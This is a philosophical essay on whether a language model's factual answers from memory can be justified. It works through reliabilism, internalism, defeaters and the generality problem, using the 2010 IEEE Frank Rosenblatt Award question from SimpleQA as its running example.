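# Can a language model's claims from memory be justified without looking anything up?

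## A model's answer from memory, and what it would take to justify it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. This training lets it answer many factual questions without consulting a document. For example, it can answer "Ulaanbaatar" when asked for the capital of Mongolia. Whether anyone has good grounds for believing such an answer is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief. Philosophers had most of the tools for addressing this question long before language models existed.

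Our example is the question of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, gives the award for work on biologically or linguistically inspired computing methods, including neural networks. The answer is Michio Sugeno. IEEE (2010) listed him in that year's awards booklet for his work on fuzzy sets, the mathematics of categories with blurred edges. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) included the question in SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 short factual questions for testing models, and other researchers have reused it since.

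The same correct answer can reach a user in four versions:

1. "Michio Sugeno." The bare answer, from memory.
2. "Michio Sugeno, according to the IEEE's 2010 awards booklet." The reference comes from memory too. The model has not opened the booklet.
3. "Michio Sugeno", with a link to the booklet, which the model has just fetched and read.
4. "Michio Sugeno. I am 90% sure."

An answer with a remembered reference can look almost identical on a screen to one with a fetched page, which is a good part of the problem. The version with a percentage is close to what researchers ask for. The sample prompt in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) includes the Rosenblatt question, forbids the model to use the internet, and requires a name followed by a confidence from 0 to 100. It also matters where that number comes from, because the certainty a model reports in words can differ from the probability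 it assigns to its answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

A wrong answer can be worded just like a correct one. The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reproduces a reply to the Rosenblatt question that names Jürgen Schmidhuber as the winner, for his work on long short-term memory networks. Schmidhuber is a prominent researcher who did work on those networks, but he did not win the award, and nothing in the wording of the reply shows the error.

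### What training leaves behind

During training, the program goes through text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. It then adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token that does come next becomes slightly more probable. Suppose the training text included the IEEE's booklet and a 2023 passage in IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine that lists Sugeno's 2010 award among his honours. Each passage, and each web page that copies either of them, leads to small adjustments in the same direction. With enough of these adjustments, "Michio" becomes the most likely start to an answer when a question contains "2010" and "Frank Rosenblatt Award". Information that a model can reproduce from its trained parameters alone is its parametric knowledge, and a factual statement it makes on that basis is a claim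 from memory.

Training on the booklet and the magazine adjusts the same parameters, as does training on the rest of the training text, so nobody can simply read off afterwards which document contributed what. A model may also have learned that the IEEE publishes an awards booklet. If so, the reference in the second version of the answer comes from the same process as the name and could be wrong in the same way.

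*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys evidence that factual recall runs largely through the network's feed-forward layers, where a pattern in the input calls up associated content, somewhat as in a lookup table. Researchers can overwrite single facts in those layers, and one method overwrites tens of thousands at once. The survey describes recall as sturdy for common knowledge and fragile for rare facts, and the winner of a specialist engineering prize is a rare fact. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of particular sources. If so, a model would absorb how people write about prizewinners better than who reported which prize. This is a philosopher's prediction and needs testing.

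With retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents while answering, picks out passages that match the question and adds them to the text the model reads. The booklet's page is then part of the input, word for word, with an address that a user can open. If the IEEE corrected an error on that page, the next answer could change without any retraining. Zhang and colleagues count easier updating and auditing as the main advantages, but they add that retrieval introduces its own errors when the search returns irrelevant or conflicting passages. The model also still needs its parameters to read the retrieved page. To separate what a model can recall from what it can find, the survey proposes running the same questions in three settings: parameters only (a closed-book test), a fixed store of documents, and live search.

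### True answers and justified ones

"Michio Sugeno" is true in all four versions, so truth cannot distinguish them. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives the standard example of what else might matter. William flips a coin and confidently believes, on no basis, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know it would, because he had only guessed. His belief lacked justification, which is the usual name for whatever makes a belief well supported. Most epistemologists think that knowledge requires more than justified true belief, but justification is the part at issue for claims from memory.

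A model can be in William's position. Kumaran and colleagues turned the SimpleQA questions into multiple choice, and the options for the Rosenblatt question were Linus Pauling, "Michael Sugeno", Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. A program that picked at random would be right a quarter of the time. One that had learned only that prizewinners are people and that Pauling was a chemist would do better, even with nothing about this award in its parameters, and its correct answer would look like any other correct answer.

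The options also give Sugeno's first name as "Michael", when it is Michio. A reader who took "Michael" from a paper in a respected journal would have a good justification for a false belief. SimpleQA's answer key contains errors too. Wei and colleagues accepted a question only when two people had independently given the same answer, then gave a random thousand of the questions to a third person. They estimated the remaining error rate at around 3%, so someone who relies on the key is well justified but will occasionally be wrong.

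As epistemologists usually use the word, a belief can be justified even if nobody has defended it. Most people have never tried to prove that five plus five is ten and would struggle if asked, yet they are justified in believing it. So a model's claim from memory can be justified even if the model gave no argument for it. The claim does need adequate support, and philosophers disagree about what support is.

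Externalists hold that facts outside the believer's own perspective can help justify a belief. Alvin Goldman developed the best-known externalist theory, reliabilism, which counts a belief as justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. For the Rosenblatt question, a reliabilist would ask how often this sort of recall gets this sort of fact right. If it nearly always does, the belief that Sugeno won has good support, even if nobody involved can explain where the name came from.

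Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on what is internal to the believer. Access internalists count only what the believer can become aware of by reflection, while others count all relevant mental states, accessible or not. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's evidentialism is an internalist view on which a belief is justified when it is the attitude that best fits the believer's evidence. An internalist would ask what the model's user has to go on. If the model gives only an answer, the user has a name and whatever they remember of how well such models have done before. If the model also fetches a page, the user has the wording of the booklet too. Suppose two users have the same memories and see the same words, but one has a reliable model and the other a poor one. Internalists must say that the two users are equally justified, while externalists can deny it.

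Laurence BonJour challenges externalism with a thought experiment, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*. Norman is a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable, but nothing he knows suggests either that he has it or that he lacks it. His clairvoyance gives him the belief, which is true, that the President is in New York City. BonJour judges that Norman's belief is unjustified. A model's recall looks similar, since the model produces a name, perhaps through a reliable process, with no visible grounds. Some externalists reply with Amia Srinivasan's case of Nour, who leaves a dinner convinced that her host is racist. She cannot say what he did to show it, but she is right because she picked up subtle cues without noticing them. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows. Other externalists grant that reliability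 alone is not enough and add a condition that the believer must meet, but on their view justification still depends partly on outside facts.

Both camps can accept a further distinction between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief because of those reasons. Suppose a user has the IEEE's booklet open on the desk, but the user's reason for believing that Sugeno won is that the name sounds distinguished. The user has what philosophers call propositional justification, since the booklet supports the belief, but lacks doxastic justification, since the belief isn't based on the booklet. The distinction matters for retrieval because a model can have the right page in its input and still produce the name from memory.

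### Reasons that take justification away

A belief can also lose its justification. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) uses the example of a bowl marked "sugar". You have good reason to think it contains sugar until you taste salt in your coffee. The taste is a defeater, a reason that removes or weakens a justification you would otherwise have. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the belief is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that your evidence bears on the matter. A web page that named another winner for 2010 would rebut the belief about Sugeno.

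The way SimpleQA's questions were chosen provides an undercutting defeater in this case. SimpleQA was meant to be hard, so it includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models of the time was wrong. A user who learns this has less reason to trust a bare answer to the Rosenblatt question from a model of that generation. How much this counts against a newer model's answer depends on that model's record with such questions.

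The selection rule may matter even if the user has never heard of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes two views of what a defeater is, using the example of widgets under a blue light. Some philosophers say the defeater is the light itself, which prevents you from knowing that a widget is blue, however reasonable your belief. Others say it is your belief that the light is blue, which undermines your justification. A user unaware of how SimpleQA's makers chose their questions may therefore be justified in believing the model's answer and still not know that it is true.

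Some defeaters are misleading. For example, a model once answered "Jürgen Schmidhuber", and a user who saw only that reply would have some reason to doubt that Sugeno won, but the IEEE's booklet removes that doubt.

### Whose justification?

People who ask whether a model's answer is justified may be asking any of three questions, which can have different answers: whether the model has a justified belief that Sugeno won, whether its assertion that he won is warranted, or whether a user is justified in believing the assertion.

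A model can have a justified belief only if it has beliefs. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) offer a technical definition, under which a model believes a statement if it gives that statement high confidence relative to the alternatives. Their candidates for a justification include tracing the answer back to training data, a written chain of reasoning, citations to sources, and the probability given by a well-calibrated model (one whose confidence matches how often it is right). They leave open which of these, if any, is adequate. Many philosophers would object to the word "believes" itself. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which are unlikely to be settled soon.

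The question about assertion is easier to answer, because we can judge a statement by the support behind it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have beliefs but still evaluates their outputs as knowledge claims. A system that says "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to the tracking data has made an unjustified assertion, whatever is happening inside it. By that standard, answering "Michio Sugeno" flatly requires more support than giving the same answer with a hedge. Some philosophers deny that a chatbot can assert anything, because they think an asserter must be open to sanction from the people it deals with, but even they can ask how well supported its words are.

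We can settle whether a user is justified in accepting a model's answer without deciding whether models have beliefs. Jennifer Lackey's case of the creationist teacher, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, shows that these questions are separate even for human speakers. Stella does not believe in evolution, but she teaches it accurately from good books. Lackey holds that Stella's pupils can come to know what she tells them, although she does not know it herself. One response is that the knowledge still began with the biologists who wrote the books. Similarly, in the case of Sugeno's award, the people who wrote the IEEE's booklet knew who had won.

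Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a speaker's intentions are needed to fix what words mean on a given occasion, such as whether "bat" refers to an animal or to sports equipment. On their view, models lack the right kind of intentions, so their outputs literally mean nothing. They also hold that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from those outputs. These claims are compatible, since tree rings have no linguistic meaning either, and a forester who counts them can be justified in a belief about the tree's age.

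The reliabilist and internalist accounts above do not require the model to believe anything. A reliabilist examines the process that produces the user's belief, which includes both the model's recall and the user's habits of trust. An internalist examines the grounds available to the user. Language models do pose a difficulty for an account on which a hearer's justification comes from a speaker who takes responsibility for what is said. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* denies that a language model can fill that role, because a model inherits the written products of human testimony without the standing of a witness. If that is right, users cannot rely on the model's assurance, but they can still treat its output as evidence.

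Testing a model can partly show how much evidence its answer provides. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) asks when a decision-maker is justified in acting on a model's recommendation, and proposes judging this by a series of behavioural tests. The most basic test is to repeat the original prompt and check whether the model's preference stays the same. A user could similarly ask the Rosenblatt question ten times. Ten different names would be a strong reason to disbelieve any of them. If the model answered "Michio Sugeno" every time, that would suggest it is not picking names at random, but a model that had firmly learned the wrong name could be just as consistent.

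## The view that reliable recall is enough

A model that gives the same wrong name ten times is consistent but useless as a source. Reliabilists would say it lacks a tendency to get such names right. If that tendency is all that justification requires, a model with good recall could be justified in answering "Michio Sugeno" without providing a booklet, link or explanation.

### Goldman's theory

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it. His reason was that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to error, while good ones, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning, mostly lead to truth. On this view, justification comes in degrees. A good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards supports a belief better than a distant glimpse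 does, and a distinct memory supports one better than a hazy memory. Goldman set no minimum reliability because he thought the ordinary concept of justification was too vague to supply one, but he did say that a process can justify beliefs even if it sometimes errs.

On his account, the believer doesn't need an argument or reason for the belief, so the theory suits a defender of bare answers.

Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, adds two attractions of reliabilism. It explains why people's desire for true beliefs goes together with their desire for justified ones. It also explains justification through causes and frequencies, without relying on a notion such as "good evidence" that would itself need explaining. Evidentialists can reply that people who use Goldman's good processes usually have good evidence too, so his examples don't show that reliability is what justifies their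 beliefs. Beddor is cautiously optimistic about reliabilism, provided that reliabilists borrow something from the evidentialists.

Memory needed special treatment. Suppose someone came to believe years ago that Lincoln was born in 1809 and believes it still. Memory took the earlier belief as its input and produced the later one. Had the earlier belief been false, a perfect memory would have produced a falsehood, and it would be odd to call the memory faulty. Goldman therefore required only conditional reliability of memory and reasoning, meaning that their outputs are mostly true when their inputs are true. His theory then has two rules:

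- If a process takes no beliefs as inputs, as in basic perception, the beliefs it produces are justified if the process is reliable.
- If a process does take beliefs as inputs, as memory and inference do, the beliefs it produces are justified if the process is conditionally reliable and the input beliefs were themselves justified.

The second rule makes the theory historical. Two people whose minds are now exactly alike can differ in what they are justified in believing, because they formed their beliefs in different ways.

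### From the training text to the user's belief

We can assume for the sake of argument that the model believes its answer about the Rosenblatt award. Training on text changed the model's parameters; the model did not first believe the IEEE's booklet and then store that belief. If no beliefs went in, the first rule applies, and the model's recall must be reliable outright. A mistaken web page in the training text then can't excuse a wrong answer, as an earlier false belief might excuse a person's memory.

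Someone might instead treat the beliefs of the people who wrote the text as the inputs. Recall would then need only conditional reliability, and the IEEE's staff had excellent grounds for their beliefs. But the second rule requires every input to be justified, and the training text contains carelessly written pages as well as the booklet. This reading also departs from Goldman, who decided, with some hesitation, to count only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process.

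The same restriction applies to the user, who reads "Michio Sugeno" on a screen and believes it. The model's computation is outside the user's head, so it is not part of the user's process, but it still affects how often that process produces true beliefs. As Beddor points out, eyesight would be unreliable in a world full of mirages, and a habit of believing a chatbot is only as reliable as the chatbot. So the user's belief is justified if the model nearly always gets this sort of question right.

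This dependence on surroundings also causes trouble. Beddor describes Renée, whose experiences all come from a deceiving demon. Many philosophers think her ordinary beliefs are justified even though perception in her world is thoroughly unreliable. Similarly, suppose someone secretly altered a model last night so that it names the wrong prizewinners. It seems harsh to call a long-standing user unjustified for trusting it this morning. Some reliabilists respond by measuring reliability in conditions that are normal for the process, so this user would count as justified.

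Errors can also build up over a long chain of steps. A fact about the award may pass from the IEEE to a web page, to other pages that copy it, to the model's parameters, to an answer and then to a reader. Goldman concedes in a note that a series of fairly reliable steps can be very unreliable as a whole, and that his rules would still count the resulting belief as justified. If each of five steps is right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent and never cancel out, the fact reaches the reader correctly only about 59% of the time. Goldman replies that the ordinary concept of justification developed without anyone noticing this problem, and that a stricter theory could deal with it. For language models, scoring the final answers, as a closed-book test does, avoids the problem in practice because it doesn't require knowing how reliable each step is.

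Even Goldman does not think reliability is quite sufficient. He imagines Jones, whose normally trustworthy parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that age are inventions. Jones goes on believing what he remembers. Goldman judges these beliefs unjustified because Jones has strong evidence against them and ignores it. He therefore adds a condition: the believer must have no other reliable process available, such as thinking through evidence they already have, that would have led them to give up the belief. A user who knows that SimpleQA was built from questions that models got wrong, and who believes a bare answer from a model of that generation without considering this, is in much the same position as Jones.

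Beddor shows that Goldman's condition gives the wrong result when the contrary evidence is itself discredited. Suppose a user reads a report that the model does badly on questions about prizes, and then learns that the report was about a different model. The user should be able to trust the model's answer again. But believing such reports is still a generally reliable process that the user could have used, and using it would have led the user to stop believing the answer. Goldman's condition therefore still implies that the user's belief is unjustified.

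Beddor's repair treats the inputs to reliable processes as reasons and lets reasons defeat one another, following a procedure from John Pollock. The user has three reasons: the model's answer, the report that undermines it, and the correction that undermines the report. All three stand at the start. In each later round, a reason stands only if no reason that stood in the previous round defeats it. In round one, the answer and the report fall, and the correction stands. In round two, the answer stands again because the report has fallen. Nothing changes after that, so the user's belief is justified. The repaired theory still defines reasons through reliability, but whether a belief is justified now depends on all the user's evidence, which is much closer to what evidentialists wanted.

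### People forget their sources too

The strongest argument for applying this view to language models comes from human memory. Most people who know that Lincoln was born in 1809 could not name the book or teacher they learned it from. If forgetting the source made a belief unjustified, most of what people believe about history and geography would be unjustified, which is very hard to accept. So forgetting a source is not enough to make a belief unjustified, and a model's inability to trace "Michio Sugeno" to the IEEE's booklet is not enough to make its answer unjustified.

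Philosophers still have to explain how such beliefs stay justified, which they call the problem of forgotten evidence. Goldman argues that the belief was justified when it was formed and a suitably reliable memory has preserved it. Sakuragi's *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence* describes a pair of cases that Goldman later used to sharpen the point. Two people hold the same memory belief, one originally on good evidence and the other on bad, and both have irretrievably forgotten that evidence. For example, one person might have read Sugeno's name in the booklet, while another took it from a website that makes up prizewinners and happened to name the right one. Years later both remember that Sugeno won. On Goldman's theory, only the person who read the booklet has a justified belief, though nothing in their present minds distinguishes the two.

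That verdict fits preservationism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* distinguishes two claims that go by this name. The first is that memory keeps whatever justification a belief had when it was formed, and the second, whose slogan is "garbage in, garbage out", is that memory cannot add any. Many philosophers accept both.

Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, starts from Descartes's observation that nobody can hold every step of a long deduction in mind at once. A mathematician at step forty relies on remembering steps one to thirty-nine. On Burge's view, memory keeps those earlier steps available, together with their justification. It does not add a further premise, "my memory is good", that would need its own support. According to *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?*, he also holds that the strength of this justification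 does not depend on how reliable the memory process is. So Burge agrees with Goldman that a justification can survive the loss of its source, but he would not base this on reliability.

Generativists hold that remembering can itself justify a belief. *Memory as an epistemically generative source* (2019) frames the dispute as whether a remembered fact is justified only because the person was once justified in believing it through some other source, which generativists deny. They cite Jennifer Lackey's case of a distracted witness who takes in some details of an event but forms a belief about them only later, on recalling the scene. Some generativists also say that seeming to remember something is a reason to believe it, much as seeming to see something is. Sven Bernecker and Thomas Grundmann add that forgetting can leave a person with a vaguer belief that is more likely to be true. Someone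 who misreads a page may come to believe that Sugeno received the award on a particular day in a particular city, and later remember only that he won in 2010.

Frise, in *Reliabilism's Memory Loss*, argues that Goldman's own rules lead to an extreme generativism. In his example, Rico forms a belief for no good reason and keeps it. Later, Rico's memory also constructs the same content from other stored information, without drawing on the old belief or any other. If this kind of reconstruction usually yields truths, Goldman's first rule makes Rico's belief justified despite how it began. Frise sees this as a problem for reliabilists, who have long presented their theory as one on which a belief's past matters. But the result helps anyone defending a model's answers, because it means that recall could justify a belief even when there was no earlier justified belief to preserve.

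### How far the comparison holds

Preservationism does little to justify the model's own claims. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that language models lack both belief and justification. Even on a looser notion of belief, training included no point at which the model considered the IEEE's booklet and accepted it on good grounds, so there may be no justified belief for its memory to preserve.

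A preservationist might answer that the people who wrote the booklet had the justification and that the model passed it on to the user. But training merges sources. A person who reads the booklet and a careless fan page can believe one and dismiss the other, while a model learns from both unless its developers have filtered one out. When the model correctly answers "Michio Sugeno", it could be like the reader of the booklet or like the person who trusted the made-up list, and usually nobody can tell which.

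The generativist version of the comparison is stronger, because human memory also merges its sources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists have largely stopped viewing memory as an archive that returns records unchanged. People reconstruct the past from memory traces and general knowledge. In the misinformation effect, a witness hears a misleading account of an event and later "remembers" details from that account. People also often recall something without any indication of where the memory came from, and use rules of thumb to decide whether they experienced it or only imagined it.

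Kourken Michaelian argues that human memory is reliable even though it is reconstructive. If so, a process can still justify beliefs when it builds its answers from merged material. Justification depends on how often the answers are true, which only testing can establish for a model. The same facts about memory count against Burge. According to *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation*, David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith object that if memory is reconstructive, every inference that relies on it has an empirical element.

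Two differences weaken the comparison. First, the evidence for reconstruction is clearest for episodic memory, which is memory of events in one's own life, whereas a prizewinner's name belongs to semantic memory, the store of general facts. (Frise doubts that the line between them is clear.) Second, people monitor their own recall by noticing how quickly a name comes and whether it feels familiar, and Michaelian thinks that these cues reliably guide what they accept. Someone who dimly associated Schmidhuber with the award might say they were unsure, but DeepSeek's published reply named him without any sign of doubt. Experiments on models' confidence can test whether they have a usable signal of this kind.

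Losing track of a belief's source may leave the belief justified for now but make it much harder to correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle for preservationists about a person who learns that a source was worthless but has forgotten ever relying on it. Suppose a website retracts its list of past prizewinners. A reader who remembers getting a name from that list will reconsider it, but one who has forgotten will keep believing it. A model that learned the name there will likewise keep repeating it until someone retrains or edits the model.

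Users also forget the source of what they learn. Someone who got "Michio Sugeno" from a chatbot last year may now remember only that he won. A preservationist would say that the belief is as good as the chatbot's answer was, while a generativist could say that remembering it has added some support. In *The justification of memory beliefs*, McGrath distinguishes whether a belief has a good history from whether a person is justified in retaining it, two questions that tend to be conflated in this dispute. The user could be reasonable in keeping the belief even if accepting it from the chatbot was careless.

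### Relying on other people's reasons

The human comparison answers an objection, but it doesn't explain where the good grounds for a model's answer are supposed to come from. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, attributes them to other people. On this account, a model lacks reflective justification, which would require access to well-grounded reasons for what it states, but it reliably passes on information that others have already justified reflectively. In the case of the award, the model gives Sugeno's name without the IEEE's reasons for listing it.

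Hila argues that reliable transmission makes a source trustworthy but is not enough for knowledge. Knowledge also requires someone to understand why a claim is true or, failing that, to consistently assess the sources they rely on. People have a duty to do this in their own fields of competence. Hila worries that if professionals accept correct answers without learning the reasons, fewer and fewer people will be able to produce or check those reasons over time. To prevent this, Hila proposes norms for individuals, institutions and legislators.

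The account explains well how a bare answer could be worth believing, but it depends heavily on the model's recall being reliable. A model can also combine fragments of text into a claim that nobody ever established, as with Schmidhuber's award. The user then has no underlying reasons to rely on. Hila's description is therefore true of only some of a model's answers, and a user needs to know which ones.

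### Reliable at what?

Reliability is a rate of success, so a single answer can be assessed for reliability only as a member of a class, and it belongs to many classes at once. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, made this problem the standard objection to reliabilism. In an example that Beddor adapts from them, Smith looks out of a window and believes there is a maple tree nearby. Her belief comes from perception, from vision, from vision in good light, and from vision on a Tuesday afternoon. These processes can differ in reliability, and Goldman's rules do not determine which one to use.

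Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions and gets 900 right. A hundred of the questions are about awards, and it gets 70 of those right. Twenty of the award questions are about obscure awards, and it gets 6 of those right. The process behind the Rosenblatt answer, "Michio Sugeno", is then 90%, 70% or 30% reliable, depending on which class of questions is used. If the class includes only this one answer, the process is perfectly reliable because the answer is true, but by that standard every lucky guess would be justified.

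One proposal is to use the class that people naturally have in mind. Beddor reports a study in which Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the television series CSI and CSI: Miami and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of 16 clips, more than half the participants chose the same verb. A follow-up found that judgements of reliability and justification were closely correlated. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, also treats whether people agree on such matters as partly an experimental question.

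The natural description of how a chatbot's user formed her belief is probably "she asked a chatbot". That description puts the Rosenblatt answer in the same 90% class as the answer about the capital of Mongolia. The result is generous and slightly strange, because a user's justification for believing an obscure claim would improve if the model got better at easy questions.

Goldman suggested that the relevant processes should be neutral about content. He wanted to rule out "believing whatever the Pope asserts", which he thought would not justify anyone's beliefs even if the Pope were infallible and the process perfectly reliable. A rule like this would exclude "obscure award questions", because that class is defined by its subject. It might not exclude "facts that few training texts mention", since a fact about any subject can be rarely mentioned. The user could then still end up with a low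 rate.

Lyons's *Algorithm and Parameters* draws on cognitive science to define the relevant class. The class is defined by the complete procedure that produced the belief and the value of every psychological variable that affected it, such as how the person's attention was divided. (Lyons calls these variables "parameters", but they are unrelated to a language model's parameters.) If we apply this to the model's own processing, a strongly learned fact and a weakly learned one could fall into different classes. A user could then have a justified belief about Ulaanbaatar and an unjustified one about Sugeno, and be unable to tell which is which because the two answers look the same. But Lyons's theory is about the believer's psychology, and the user may read and accept both answers in exactly the same way, which would put both beliefs in the same class.

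Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that existing solutions to the generality problem do not let us divide the process more finely in cases like this. An AI system may be reliable over a substantial range of inputs but not over all possible inputs. He proposes leaving the process broad and measuring its reliability over a restricted range. A habit of believing a chatbot could then justify beliefs about capital cities but not about obscure prizes. This seems to me the most natural verdict on the example, though someone still has to say where the range ends, and the user may not know.

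Juan Comesaña proposes including the believer's evidence in the description of the process. The relevant class for the user would be "believing that Sugeno won on the basis of this evidence". Beddor replies that there are also many ways to describe the evidence. It could be "an answer from a model", "a bare name from a model" or "a bare name from a model in reply to a question about an obscure award", and each description has its own success rate.

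Using the exact experience doesn't help either. Suppose Smith sees a leaf with a shape that only maples have, but she doesn't know this and would have believed it was a maple leaf whatever its shape. Her experience is a perfect sign of a maple, yet her belief seems unjustified. Similarly, a detail in a model's reply might be a perfect sign that the reply is correct, but it wouldn't help justify a user's belief in the reply if the user didn't know what the detail indicated.

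Beddor concludes that everyone faces the generality problem. Take the user who has the booklet open but believes in Sugeno's award because his name sounds distinguished. Anyone who faults this user has to describe what the belief is based on, and can describe it more broadly or more narrowly. An internalist who tells users to go by a model's track record also has to say which record.

Goldman's treatment of Jones gives an answer for some users, though it doesn't settle the general problem. Suppose a user knows that the model got only 6 of 20 obscure award questions right. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, but even 52% is poor support for an outright belief that Sugeno won. A user who believes it anyway is ignoring evidence they already have, so the belief is unjustified even if the relevant class is the one with the 90% rate. A user who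 has seen only the 90% figure has no such evidence to ignore, and reliabilists who favour different classes will disagree about whether that user's belief is justified.

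## The view that a claim needs grounds someone can inspect

Reliabilists disagree about which success rate decides whether a user may believe "Michio Sugeno". Their critics make a more basic objection. They think a success rate can't justify a belief if nobody involved is aware of it, because somebody must be able to examine the grounds. Versions of this view differ on whether that person must be the believer, an expert the believer relies on, or anyone who cares to check. A chatbot user's belief is much easier to justify on some of these versions than on others.

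### Norman and Truetemp

Before BonJour discusses Norman, the clairvoyant who is right about where the President is, he presents three other clairvoyants, whom Hauptli (2013) describes in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. Samantha has evidence that the President is somewhere else. Casper has tested his power many times without ever confirming it. Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that nobody has such powers. An externalist can exclude all three by adding that the believer must have no good reason to doubt the belief or the process behind it. Norman meets this condition because he has no evidence either way. BonJour still finds him irresponsible. He says people have a duty to reflect critically on what they believe, and Norman would find on reflection that he knows of no way he could have learned where the President is.

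BonJour also imagines that Norman believes, from ordinary sources, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If Norman had to bet on either this belief or the one from his clairvoyance, BonJour says, the rational choice would be the one about the Attorney General, even though his clairvoyance never fails.

In a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, reproduced in the blog post *Mr. True-Temp* (2006), a surgeon implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the correct figure. Truetemp has no idea that the device is there and never checks a thermometer. Lehrer holds that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, although his thoughts about it are true and come from a reliable process.

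A model that answers "Michio Sugeno" from memory resembles both Norman and Truetemp. It produces the right name but has no record of which document the name came from. Its developers gave it this ability, much as the surgeon gave Truetemp his. But BonJour and Lehrer can stipulate that their characters are reliable, which nobody can do for a model. A model may also have more evidence about its own reliability than Norman does, since its training text probably includes articles about how often language models get things wrong, and its activations may carry some signal of whether an answer is right.

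The user's position is different again, because the user knows that the answer came from a device, while Truetemp doesn't know that his thoughts do. A user who has never wondered whether chatbots are accurate is fairly close to Norman, unlike one who has read test results.

### How reliabilists reply

One of Goldman's replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, is that Norman's belief starts out justified but something defeats it. An ordinary adult has plenty of reason to distrust a belief about the President that has no apparent source. But BonJour described Norman as having no such reason. Goldman also required that no other reliable process would have overturned the belief if the believer had used it. BonJour attacked this condition with the example of Cecil, a historian who answers a question by sound research but also owns a crystal ball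 that is usually right and would have been wrong this time. Goldman's condition seems to make Cecil's belief unjustified because he didn't consult the ball. Similarly, a user who has read in the IEEE's booklet that Sugeno won shouldn't lose the justification for believing it just because a usually reliable chatbot would have named Schmidhuber.

*Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) rejects several existing replies and proposes another kind of defeat, based on monitoring. A properly functioning mind monitors its own thoughts and ought to flag a belief like Norman's. This version suits language models better than Goldman's because it replaces a dispute about intuitions with something researchers can test. If a model has a working monitor, its unflagged answers deserve more trust than Norman's belief, but without one, the comparison with Norman counts more strongly against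 the model.

Goldman later proposed that people judge beliefs against mental lists of approved processes, such as sight and memory, and disapproved ones, such as clairvoyance. This may explain why people react so differently to beliefs that come from chatbots, which have no settled place on either list yet, but it doesn't establish which list chatbots belong on.

Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, argues that Lehrer left too much out of the Truetemp case. People who acquire a new perceptual faculty need a long and difficult adaptation to develop new neural circuitry and skills. Truetemp's designers would have had to supply all of that, as well as implanting a device under his scalp. Beebe finds that once readers realise this, they stop thinking that Truetemp's beliefs are unjustified. A model does rather well on this point, because its recall developed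 together with the rest of its abilities. Its user is more like Truetemp just after surgery, before he has had time to adapt. Users can learn from experience when to trust a chatbot, but they learn little this way about obscure prizes, since hardly anyone finds out later that the name was wrong.

Arguments against reliabilism that depend on people's reaction to the Truetemp case are also weaker than they looked, because that reaction changes with what people read beforehand. In *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) gave people the case either first or after other examples. Those who had just read a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature, and those who had just read a clear case of ignorance were more willing.

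The reply that helps an informed user most comes from BonJour. He grants that an outside observer who knew how reliable Norman was could use him as an instrument, like a thermometer. Norman can't do this because he doesn't know his own record. A user who has seen benchmark results is in the observer's position. If the results show that a model gets 70% of questions about awards right, the user can state and check that figure, so access internalists can accept it as a reason, as can reliabilists. It supports a bet on Sugeno at the right odds, though not an outright belief. But the justification now depends on the user's awareness of the record, as internalists require.

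A track record supports a model's claims only if the answers were checked independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Vogel's case of Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without any reason to think it accurate. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. After enough of these readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable. A user who asks a chatbot about fifty prizes, believes every answer and counts fifty successes is reasoning the same way. The user would have counted fifty successes even if some answers were wrong, whereas checking them against the awarding bodies' own lists could have revealed the errors.

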